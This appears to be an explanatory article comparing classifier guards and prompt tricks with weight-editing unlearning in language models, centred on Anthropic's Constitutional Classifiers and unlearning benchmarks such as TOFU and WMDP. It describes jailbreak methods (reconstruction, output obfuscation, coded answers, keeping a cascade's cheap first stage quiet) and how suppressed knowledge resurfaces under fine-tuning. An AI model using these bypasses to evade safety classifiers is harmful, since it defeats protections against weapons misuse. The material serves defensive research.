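# External guards and weight-editing unlearning in language models: what each removes, how each fails, and whether suppressed knowledge is forgotten

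## What is the difference between guarding a model and changing its weights?

A large language model is a program that predicts, one piece at a time, how a text is likely to continue. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of documents, which usually contains things the developer does not want the model to give out. The developer can guard the model by leaving it unchanged and putting something between it and its users, such as a filter that withholds certain answers. Alternatively, the developer can change the model itself so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the unwanted documents, which researchers call unlearning.

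Interest in unlearning began with privacy. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, lets people demand that a company delete their personal data. Unlearning papers commonly assume that the article covers trained models as well as stored records, though Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that this is still very much up for debate. Another reason is copyright. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) begin *SoK*, their survey of unlearning for language models, by citing the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. A third reason is misuse. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, want to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or attack computer systems.

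These motives lead to different requirements. A person who files a deletion request may want the record removed from the model even if it would never have appeared in an answer. With weapons knowledge, hardly anyone minds if it stays in the model as long as nobody can extract it.

### Inside the model

The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that represents the token. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, and each layer combines the lists it receives into new ones, called activations. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again.

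The weights, or parameters, determine what the layers do with the numbers. A large model has billions of them. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every user and request, unlike the activations. Whatever the model knows from training is in the weights, but nobody can identify which ones hold a given fact. Bogen and colleagues contrast this with a database, where an engineer can find an entry and delete it.

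Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a small set of examples, which changes its weights. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, used it to make Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, stop recalling the Harry Potter books. The fine-tuning took about one hour, compared with more than 184,000 hours of processor time for the original training. Before fine-tuning, the model continued the words "Harry Potter studies" with "magic" at a probability of 22% and with "the" at 9%. After 120 steps of fine-tuning, which changed only the weights, the probabilities for the same prompt were zero to four decimal places for "magic" and 57% for "the".

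### The two approaches as formulas

Write $x$ for the user's request, $\theta$ for the weights and $f(x;\theta)$ for the model's answer. A guarded system returns

$$G_{out}(f(G_{in}(x);\theta))$$

where $G_{in}$ acts on the request before the model receives it and $G_{out}$ acts on the answer before the user does. Either of them may do nothing. An unlearned model returns

$$f(x;\theta')$$

with new weights $\theta'$ and nothing around them. The mechanisms in the rest of this account differ in where they act:

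| Mechanism | What it touches | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier gate | The request, the answer or both; it scores them, and blocks or reroutes whatever scores above a threshold | $\theta$ |
| Rewritten prompt | The words of the request, for example through an added instruction | $\theta$ |
| Soft prompt | The embeddings; learned vectors that match no actual word go in beside those of the user's tokens | $\theta$ |
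| Weight edit | The weights | $\theta'$ |

Some gates read the model's activations instead of its text. The first formula needs a slight extension to cover them, because they use values computed inside $f$, but they still leave $\theta$ unchanged.

Guards are often called "training-free", but this is true only of the model being guarded. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, trained a small separate model to recognise requests about the topic to forget. When it flags a request, the guard disturbs the request's embeddings before the large model processes them. An automatic search set the strength of the disturbance by trying slightly more and slightly less, then moving towards whichever brought the answers closer to the desired result. None of this training changed the large models behind the guard, which had up to 236 billion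 parameters.

### The standard for unlearning

The usual test of an unlearning edit divides the training data into a forget set, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, on which the model should perform as before. The edit succeeds if the resulting model is indistinguishable from a retrained reference, which is a new model trained from scratch on the retain set alone.

Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so the same data can yield many different sets of weights. The strict definition therefore compares probabilities. If $\theta_r$ stands for the reference's weights, then for every set $T$ of possible weights

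$$P(\theta' \in T) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(\theta_r \in T) + \delta$$

and the same must hold with $\theta'$ and $\theta_r$ exchanged. The smaller $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are, the harder it is to tell the two apart. At zero they have the same distribution, which is exact unlearning. For neural networks the only known way to get there is to retrain all or part of the model, according to *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), a report on a research competition. For a large language model that cost is usually out of the question, and avoiding it was the point of unlearning in the first place.

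Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer (2020), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed an easier target called weak unlearning, which requires only that the model's outputs have the same distribution as the reference model's. They proposed it because it is hard to understand how a neural network represents knowledge internally, so matching the weights may not be feasible. Anything that meets the strict definition also meets the weak one, but not the reverse. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) shows that models whose outputs pass as unlearned can still differ internally from retrained ones.

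The weak definition does not mention weights, so a guard can satisfy it. Liu and colleagues adopt it for that reason, since their users never see the weights. But a guard that answers every question about a forgotten person with a stock refusal does not meet the definition, because a model that had never encountered the person would be more likely to guess than to refuse in set phrases. This is why Liu and colleagues disturb the embeddings rather than have their classifier block the request.

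Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) argue in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* that closeness of weights is the wrong goal. They illustrate this with a model of two weights that computes $a \cdot b \cdot x$. If $a$ is 1,000, changing $b$ by 0.01 moves the output for $x = 1$ by 10. Weights can also be far apart and compute the same function, as the pairs (2, 3) and (6, 1) do, and large networks have many such equivalent settings. This is a sound objection to measuring plain distance between weights. It does not apply to the probabilistic definition, because a bound on the weights there also holds for anything computed from them, including outputs. But such bounds exist mainly for much simpler models, as Alkhatib and colleagues also note, so in practice researchers compare behaviour.

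Even a model retrained without a piece of data, the reference for unlearning, may still produce that data. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a phone number, which the retrained model may generate because it learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. Whether a developer should care about the training history or the output is part of a wider dispute over what counts as forgetting.

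### Four common tests

*Who's Harry Potter?* is now used as a test of unlearning as well as a method. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) describes the test. The model answers 300 questions related to the books, and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, scores the answers from 0 to 5 for how much familiarity with the books they show. Researchers use ordinary benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge to check for damage to the model's other abilities.

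*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to generate 200 fictional authors and 20 questions and answers about each. A model learns all of them through fine-tuning and must then forget 2, 10 or 20 authors while keeping the others. Because the authors exist nowhere else, making the reference model takes little compute. It only requires fine-tuning the same starting model without the authors in the forget set.

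WMDP, a test by Li and colleagues, measures hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity with four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing scores 25% on average. A good result is a score near 25% with little loss of general knowledge. The questions cover topics close to the dangerous material but leave out the most sensitive parts, so the score is only a proxy, and a model that scores high may still be unable to help anyone build a weapon. The original paper reports 4,157 questions, while *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) lists about 1,270 in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry.

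*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares an edited model with a retrained one, using real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. Three of its six criteria are whether the edited model repeats passages word for word, whether it can answer questions about them, and whether an outsider could tell that the text had been in the training data. An edit can fail this last test by going too far, because text with an abnormally low probability stands out as much as text the model knows well. The other three criteria matter to the company that runs the model. They are whether the model keeps its general performance, and whether the editing method can handle large forget sets and repeated requests.

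Most such tests check only the model's outputs. This is appropriate if outsiders can access only those outputs, but they often have access to more.

### What an outsider can reach

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into black-box, grey-box and white-box. Grey-box access includes both reading token probabilities and fine-tuning. To compare guards with edits, we need to separate these two, which gives four levels of access: chatting with the model, reading its token probabilities, fine-tuning it through a company's service, and holding the weights.

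Odile Tarn, born on 14 March 1957, is an invented author like those in TOFU. Two copies of a model have learned Tarn's profile. One is behind a gate that checks requests and answers for anything about Tarn. The other has no gate, but its developer has edited its weights to make it forget Tarn.

When someone who can only chat with the models asks for the date of birth, the guarded model returns a refusal, and the edited model returns a wrong date or a statement that it has no information. Neither response reveals the date, although the refusal suggests that there is something to protect.

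Some services also return the probabilities of the likeliest tokens, typically the top five, according to *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025). A gate that blocks the whole reply blocks these numbers too. A guard that only rewrites the prompt does not, and since the numbers come from intact weights, the true year may sit just below the answer on display. An edited model can have the same weakness. Maini and colleagues warn of an "illusion of forgetting", in which the model's top answer is now wrong but the right one is as probable as before. To catch this they compute a truth ratio:

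$$R = \frac{\text{average probability of several false answers}}{\text{probability of the true answer, reworded}}$$

with each probability adjusted for the length of the answer. They then test whether the ratios over the forget set are distributed as they are for the reference. Nobody should expect the probability of 1957 to be zero, since a model that had never met Tarn would still find it a plausible year for an author's birth.

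Fine-tuning through a service lets a customer train a private version of the model on the company's machines. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports that most commercial offerings include this option and cites an early experiment in which as few as ten examples, costing under $0.20, compromised a model's safety training. Suppose a customer fine-tunes both the guarded and the edited copy on other facts about Tarn, with no mention of the birth date. The guarded model probably still has the date in its weights, so secrecy depends on whether the company also runs the guard on customers' versions. For the edited model, secrecy depends on whether the edit removed the date. If the date comes back after training on text that does not contain it, it was still in the weights, as is often the case with edited models.

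The last case is a person who has downloaded the weights. The gate is a separate program, so they need not run it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes guard models in this situation as trivial to disable, and without the gate a plain question will get the model to reveal 14 March 1957. Training a model to refuse is little better protection, since fine-tuning can undo it; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges safeguards in general much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. A person who downloads the edited model has $\theta'$ and has never had the original $\theta$. They can fine-tune it without limit and study its activations, so the date is safe only if the edit actually removed it.

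This is the only level at which an edit can offer something that a guard inherently cannot. But as Thaker and colleagues observe of personal data, an edit made after the developer has released the original weights cannot recall the copies already in circulation.

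## How does a classifier decide what to block?

A classifier gate blocks or reroutes anything it scores above a threshold, so what it stops depends on how it computes the scores and how high the threshold is.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described two generations of such a gate in detail. Its Constitutional Classifiers guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their main target is the universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that gets past a model's safeguards on most harmful requests in a domain. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* that they chose this target because a non-expert trying to make a weapon would need detailed answers to many different questions and could not check whether they were right. A trick that works once or twice would therefore be of little use.

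### From written rules to training data

The process begins with a constitution, a plain-English document that lists the categories of content the model may and may not produce. For chemical weapons, the permitted categories include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, and the forbidden ones include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the same work, gives the example of rules that allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

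A language model then turns the rules into training examples. Sharma and colleagues used a model without safety training, since a safety-trained one would refuse to write many of the harmful examples. It wrote requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers made more examples by translating these, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also had a model invent new attacks, and they added harmless requests from contractors.

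The permitted categories are there to limit false positives. Without examples of harmless chemistry, a classifier can learn to block chemistry in general. If the classifier blocks too much or too little, the developer can rewrite the rules, generate new examples and retrain it. Anthropic did this in August 2026 for its model Claude Fable 5, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the retrained classifier diverted about 85% fewer biology questions to a less capable model.

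### Scoring the request and the answer

The first generation had two classifiers, both language models fine-tuned for the job. The input classifier receives the user's request inside a template that describes the task, and it predicts the verdict as the next token. Besides requests about forbidden topics, it learns to block attempts to set up a code between user and model, because a coded answer could get past the other classifier.

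The output classifier checks the model's answer as it streams to the user. If it checked only the finished answer, the user would either have to wait for the whole answer or see harmful text before the check. The classifier therefore estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer as soon as this score exceeds the threshold.

Training it is awkward, because each label applies to a whole answer and the classifier has to give a score after each piece of one. Let $z_s$ be the raw score after token $s$. During training, the prediction that has to match the label is

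$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{s \le t} \sigma(z_s)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any raw score into a number between 0 and 1. At the start $\omega$ is 0, and each token's score counts on its own. By three-quarters of the way through training, $\omega$ has risen to 1, and $p_t$ is simply the highest score so far. This matches how the gate works in use, since it cannot undo a decision to stop, however harmless the next sentence would have been. Sharma and colleagues do not use the maximum from the start because it makes training unstable.

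Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds separately. They tried many pairs, one threshold for each classifier, and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. On longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with chatbots, the guarded system could refuse at most 0.5 percentage points more than the unguarded model. The limit was 5% for single WildChat requests and 5 extra percentage points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

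### Testing the first generation

Anthropic tested a prototype by inviting 405 red-teamers, people who look for a system's weaknesses by attacking it with its owner's permission. About 183 actively took part. They tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all of them. A language model graded each answer against a checklist of key information drawn from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's.

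The participants submitted 113 reports over more than 3,000 estimated hours. None passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. The exercise also exposed a software bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues later reran a sample of the red-teamers' prompts to measure what each part of the system contributed. A safety-trained model without classifiers gave harmful answers to about 14% of the prompts, compared with 2% with the input classifier and 0.5% with both classifiers.

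But the prototype was far too cautious to use as a product, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The much better figures in the paper's abstract are for a later version, which used smaller classifiers and rules about chemical weapons only. That version raised the cost of running the model by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals was about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which Anthropic notes was not statistically significant. In automated tests, this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

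The defence did less well in a week-long public trial in February 2025, in which anyone could try to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total. Four of them got through all eight, one using what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. However, participants had an automatic grader that told them when an answer was good enough, which a real attacker would not have.

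### Reading both sides together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two general weaknesses that further attacks exposed, which it calls reconstruction and output obfuscation. In reconstruction, an attacker scatters fragments of a forbidden request through harmless material, and the input classifier misses it. In output obfuscation, the model disguises its answer so that it looks harmless without the request. Both work because neither classifier checked the request and the answer together.

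These bypasses also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of them correctly, but it scored 49% under one bypass and 32.3% under another, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. An attacker who uses the second bypass gets past the classifier but receives advice from a much less competent model. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between the two results suggests someone could find a bypass that weakens the model even less.

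The redesign replaced the two separate classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first scores the request alone, then scores the answer in small batches as the model writes it, each time alongside the request. A coded answer that looks like cookery on its own is easier to recognise next to the request that set up the code. The redesign needed no new training method, because the existing input classifier worked well in the new role.

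The researchers compared the designs by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, which they defined as attacks that drew answers to more than five of eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took 27 hours to find on average. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

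The rate appears to have halved, but the counts are small. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and there would be two or fewer by chance about a fifth of the time. The increase in running cost is more certain. The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair because a larger model had to process the answers as well as the requests.

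### A cheaper first look

Nearly all traffic is harmless, so it is wasteful to run the best classifier on everything. A cascade has a cheap classifier screen every exchange and calls on the expensive one only when the first score is high. The first stage can afford many false alarms, since they lead to a second check and not to a refusal. The average cost is given by a formula in Cunningham, Peng and colleagues' *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study:

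$$C = C_1 + f \cdot C_2$$

Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the costs of the two stages, and $f$ is the fraction of harmless traffic that goes on to the second. In Anthropic's cascade the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the second stage on everything costs 1, the cascade costs

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

The first stage accounts for more than three-quarters of that total. Even if it passed nothing on, the total would still be at least 0.33, so further reductions had to come from the first stage itself.

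In practice, the whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Most of this saving came from a newer second-stage classifier and more efficient software, which together cut compute threefold even without the cascade.

If an attacker can keep the first stage's score low, a cascade never runs its stronger classifier. The red-teaming found no sign that this made the system easier to break, with 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier alone. None of the five was a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all eight questions at the required level of detail. However, according to a footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

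### Probes on the model's own activations

The guarded model already computes activations for every token as it processes a request and writes an answer. A linear probe reuses them. It is a simple formula that takes the activations at one position in the text and returns a probability that the exchange is harmful:

$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

$\psi_t$ is a single list of the activations at token $t$ from all the layers, and $W$ contains one weight for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds a constant $b$. The function $\sigma$, the same one used in the output classifier, turns the total into a value between 0 and 1. Training sets only $W$ and $b$.

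Running a probe takes almost no computation compared with running a separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

A single token is poor evidence, though, because a word can set off the probe in a perfectly innocent sentence. During training the researchers therefore average the raw scores over a sliding window of the latest $M$ tokens:

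$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\left(W^\top \psi_{t-k} + b\right)$$

They found that a window of about 16 tokens worked best. Suppose one token in the window has a raw score of 5 and the other fifteen have −3. The high token alone would give a probability of 0.99, but the window's average score is −2.5, which gives 0.08. If all sixteen tokens score 2, the probability is 0.88, even though none scores as high as 5. Averaging over the entire text could miss a short dangerous passage in a long document, because the rest of the text would pull the average down.

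In use, the system replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more influence than older ones. It has to store only one number between tokens instead of the last sixteen scores.

The other difficulty is again that labels cover whole exchanges. Imagine two exchanges that open with the same harmless paragraph, after which one becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 for the shared paragraph, because the label is 1 in one case and 0 in the other. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the training error at each token by

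$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant, which they set to 1. Tokens with low scores then count for next to nothing, and the probe can treat the opening paragraph as harmless without a penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange receives a large weight, which suits a gate that ends the answer at the first alarm.

On about 7,000 recorded attacks, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and better than a classifier a third of that size. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe and the separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone.

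It is less clear whether probes are harder to fool than ordinary classifiers. Anthropic's summary of the redesign, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, argues that they are, because an attacker can manipulate what a model writes more easily than its internal activations. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had warned that probes might do worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model the attacker is manipulating. The 7,000 recorded attacks cannot settle this because the attackers were working against other defences.

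### The final system

The version for production uses the probe as the first stage. When the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange too, and the final score combines both:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Since the first stage uses almost no compute, the cascade formula gives a relative compute of about 0.055, down from 0.43, which is close to the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. Compute fell by a factor of about 40 compared with the original exchange classifier. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic puts the remaining overhead at roughly 1% of the compute used to run the model.

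Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this system and sent about 198,000 queries. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. They faced the probe directly, so the result is some evidence that probes don't collapse under direct attack.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Cost (old design = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
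| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The three newer designs together had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with the 18 to 19 expected at the old rate. Some improvement is therefore likely, although the conditions changed between rounds. Before testing the cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave the red-teamers more help, for example by showing them sample questions with their grading checklists. The final system clearly needs less compute than the cascade, but there is much less reason to think it is more robust. It had one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries, and at the cascade's rate that many queries would produce fewer than two on average, so the result is consistent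 with no improvement.

The size of the drop in the last column depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the final rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the first generation, based on the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the first-generation design and ran it on production traffic, it refused only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the cascade did.

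Google has also added probes to its deployed Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). The research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) says the two companies independently reached strikingly similar designs.

### Who gets flagged

A flag rate of 0.05% means that the gate stops one exchange in 2,000. We can't work out from this rate alone how many of those exchanges were harmful, because that depends on how common harmful requests are. Anthropic's papers do not report how common they are in its production traffic.

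Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, and one in 100,000 is a real attempt to get help with a weapon. That makes 100 attempts. Suppose also that the gate catches 95 of them. At a flag rate of 0.05% it flags 5,000 exchanges in all, so the other 4,905 flags, or 98%, fall on harmless users. In general,

$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{\text{prevalence} \times \text{share of attempts caught}}{\text{flag rate}}$$

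and here this is $0.00001 \times 0.95 / 0.0005 = 0.019$. If attempts were ten times as common, 81% of the flags would still be wrong. For half of them to be right, about one exchange in 3,800 would have to be an attempt to get help with a weapon. Even a perfect gate that caught all 100 attempts would have the same trouble at this flag rate, because there are not enough attempts to fill 5,000 flags.

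Chemists, nurses and biology students are wrongly blocked far more often than most users, who never ask about toxins or pathogens and may use the service for years without being blocked. Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic.

The acceptable false-positive rate depends on what happens after a flag. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each conversation for misuse right after it has responded. On Claude Fable 5, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier classifies as potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. In the invented example, that rate would produce about 100,000 false alarms, twenty times the gate's total number of flags. But the user has already received the answer by then, and the assessment includes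 a priority score for human review, so a false alarm wastes some of a reviewer's time without blocking the answer.

### An open guard built the same way

Anthropic has not released its classifiers' weights. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from Astroware AI, applies the same general method to a guard that anyone can download. Its constitution has 46 policies with 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, the developers generated harmless counterparts that keep the topic and much of the vocabulary but change the intent, so that the classifier cannot rely on alarming words.

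The smaller version, with 0.8 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones across seven public benchmarks. It outperformed open guards with up to 27 billion parameters on a combined measure of both errors. A version with 4 billion parameters lowered the false positive rate to 3.5%. The developers attribute most of the apparent misses to wrong labels in the benchmarks.

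The 4.3% figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 0.05%, because the benchmarks contain many borderline prompts, while most production requests are nowhere near the border. On OR-Bench, which also has many borderline prompts, Sharma and colleagues were themselves willing to accept up to 5 percentage points of extra refusals.

More importantly, the two guards examine different text. HaloGuard 1.0 scores only the request, before the model has written anything, so if a disguised forbidden request gets through, it cannot catch the problem in the reply. Anthropic built its exchange classifier for this reason. Because HaloGuard's weights are public, an attacker can also test prompts on a private copy for as long as they like before sending one to the guarded service.

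## Can changing the prompt make a model act as if it had forgotten?

A classifier gate stops an exchange or sends it to another model. To make the original model answer as if it didn't know the topic, a developer has to change its input instead, by adding a plain-language instruction or learned vectors, or by putting noise into the embeddings of the user's request.

### Asking the model to forget

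Thaker and colleagues tried the simplest version in 2024. Before every question, they put a short instruction to answer as if the model had never known the Harry Potter books and not to reveal that it had unlearned anything. This halved Llama-2-7B's score on the familiarity test. Twenty steps of fine-tuning lowered the score further, but the instruction worked better on larger models. Llama-2-13B with the instruction showed less familiarity with the books than the 7B model did after those 20 steps. GPT-4 had the lowest score because it refused to answer questions about Harry Potter.

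The instruction also interfered with questions unrelated to the books. HellaSwag tests common sense by asking the model to pick the most plausible of four endings to a short description. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on it fell from 0.577 to 0.189, which is worse than guessing. Scores on two of the three other benchmarks hardly changed. Thaker and colleagues concluded that these models may be highly sensitive to how a question is phrased.

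On TOFU, the same approach did not change the model's answers. Liu and colleagues had more effect with an instruction that listed the authors to forget and asked for incorrect answers about them. They measured how much of the true answer's wording the model reproduced, on a scale from 0 to 1. With two authors on the list, the overlap for those two fell from 0.93 to 0.57, but it also fell from 0.98 to 0.62 for the authors the model was supposed to remember. Answers about real, famous writers got worse as the list grew, with overlap falling from 0.90 without the instruction to 0.60 with two names on the list and 0.26 with twenty. The model seems to have applied the request for incorrect answers to authors in general.

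Stronger models are not always better at acting as if they had forgotten. When Liu and colleagues told dozens of models to answer WMDP questions incorrectly, the instruction had less effect on models that had initially scored higher. The effect also varied between versions of the same model. The same instruction cut the biology score of one version of Mistral-7B-Instruct from 65.6% to 24.0%, but that of another only from 67.6% to 63.2%. A developer who relies on an instruction would have to retest it after every model update.

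### Teaching by wrong examples

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. In 2023 Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju used this ability in a method they called in-context unlearning. The prompt starts with items from the forget set, each with a wrong label, such as a favourable film review marked "negative". Some correctly labelled items follow, and then the question. The wrong labels are meant to lower the model's confidence about the forget-set items to roughly what it would be if the model had never trained on them.

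The method was designed for classification, which has only a few possible labels. *GUARD* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on open-ended questions. On the TOFU task with two authors to forget, the overlap between the model's answers and the true ones fell from 0.99 to 0.48 on Llama-2-7B, fairly close to the 0.41 of a retrained reference model. On Phi-1.5, a smaller model, it fell to 0.06, far below the reference's 0.43. Llama-2-7B also still answered some questions correctly, such as that one invented author's father was a civil engineer.

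The examples also take up space in the prompt. A handful of reviews will fit, but a forget set of several thousand will not.

### Checking the answer instead

Thaker and colleagues had much more success on TOFU when they let the model answer freely and then withheld any answer that mentioned an author it was supposed to forget. They tried four ways of checking for these mentions. The first number in the table is the share of questions about those authors that the system refused, and the second is the share of questions about the other authors that it answered correctly.

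| Check on the answer | 2 authors to forget | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the authors' names | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.94 / 1.0 | 0.92 / 1.0 |
| Ask GPT-4 | 0.95 / 0.998 | 0.975 / 0.996 | 0.922 / 0.995 |
| Ask Llama-2-7B | 0.825 / 0.753 | 0.995 / 0.099 | 0.925 / 0.212 |
| Llama-2-7B with a trained classification layer | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.97 / 0.93 |

When given ten names to check, Llama-2-7B flagged almost everything. Training one extra layer on top of it mostly fixed this and needed only one graphics processor. This matters to organisations that can't send their data to an outside model, such as a hospital with private patient records, an example Thaker and colleagues give.

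The plain name search did about as well as GPT-4 because nearly every question in TOFU contains the name of exactly one author. A search for "Odile Tarn" catches every question that names Tarn, but it would miss a question about "the novelist born on 14 March 1957". Thaker and colleagues concluded that a benchmark this easy to filter needs less trivial connections between its items.

Filtering answers does not work on WMDP, because each answer is a single letter, which does not show whether the question was dangerous. Thaker and colleagues therefore had Llama-2-7B check the question. It first decided whether the question was about a subject such as biology or computer science, and if so, whether it would suit an ordinary college exam. If it would not, the system told the main model to give a random incorrect answer. The biology score fell from 63.7% to 47.5%, still far above the 31.2% of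 RMU, a weight edit that disrupts the model's activations on hazardous text. However, the filter reduced accuracy less on related subjects. Accuracy on ordinary virology questions fell from 52.4% to 48.2% with the filter and to 25.9% with RMU.

These tests assumed that users ask ordinary questions and do not try to get around the guard. Thaker and colleagues offered their guards as baselines that any method needing more computation should beat, and as a stopgap for hiding revoked data until the developer can edit the model.

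### Learned vectors in place of words

Finding the right wording for an instruction takes trial and error. A soft prompt replaces this search with training. The developer places a few vectors in front of the embeddings of the user's tokens and adjusts the vectors until the model behaves as desired. Researchers introduced the method in 2021 as an alternative to fine-tuning that needs fewer resources.

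SPUL, the method in *Soft Prompting for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Bhaila, Van and Wu, 2024), puts the same learned vectors before every request, 30 of them in the main experiments. No classifier decides which requests are about the forget set, so the vectors have to make the model treat those requests differently from others.

Write $\phi$ for the learned vectors and $x$ for the embeddings of a request. Training minimises a total of three penalties:

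$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_f + \alpha \mathcal{L}_r + \beta \mathcal{L}_{kl}$$

The forgetting term $\mathcal{L}_f$ covers the forget set. For each item it picks a random label from a list of empty answers such as "neutral", "unknown" or "None", and it is large when the model gives that label a low probability. The term $\mathcal{L}_r$ covers the retain set and is large when the model gives the true label a low probability. The last term compares the model with itself on the retain set:

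$$\mathcal{L}_{kl} = \sum_{x \in \text{retain set}} \mathrm{KL}\big(h_\theta(\phi, x)\,\|\,h_\theta(x)\big)$$

Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the model's probability distribution over answers without the soft prompt, and $h_\theta(\phi, x)$ is the distribution with it. KL measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much weight the developer gives to the retained data relative to forgetting.

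At each step, the training software calculates how a small change in each vector would affect the total, then moves the vectors to lower it. The weights $\theta$ stay fixed. For Llama-2-7B, Bhaila and colleagues count 1.19 million trained numbers, compared with 6.74 billion weights.

The SPUL experiments used two collections of reviews, where the model had to classify each review as positive or negative, and a mixture of hazardous WMDP questions and harmless science questions. Llama-2-7B was first fine-tuned on all the data so that it had something to forget.

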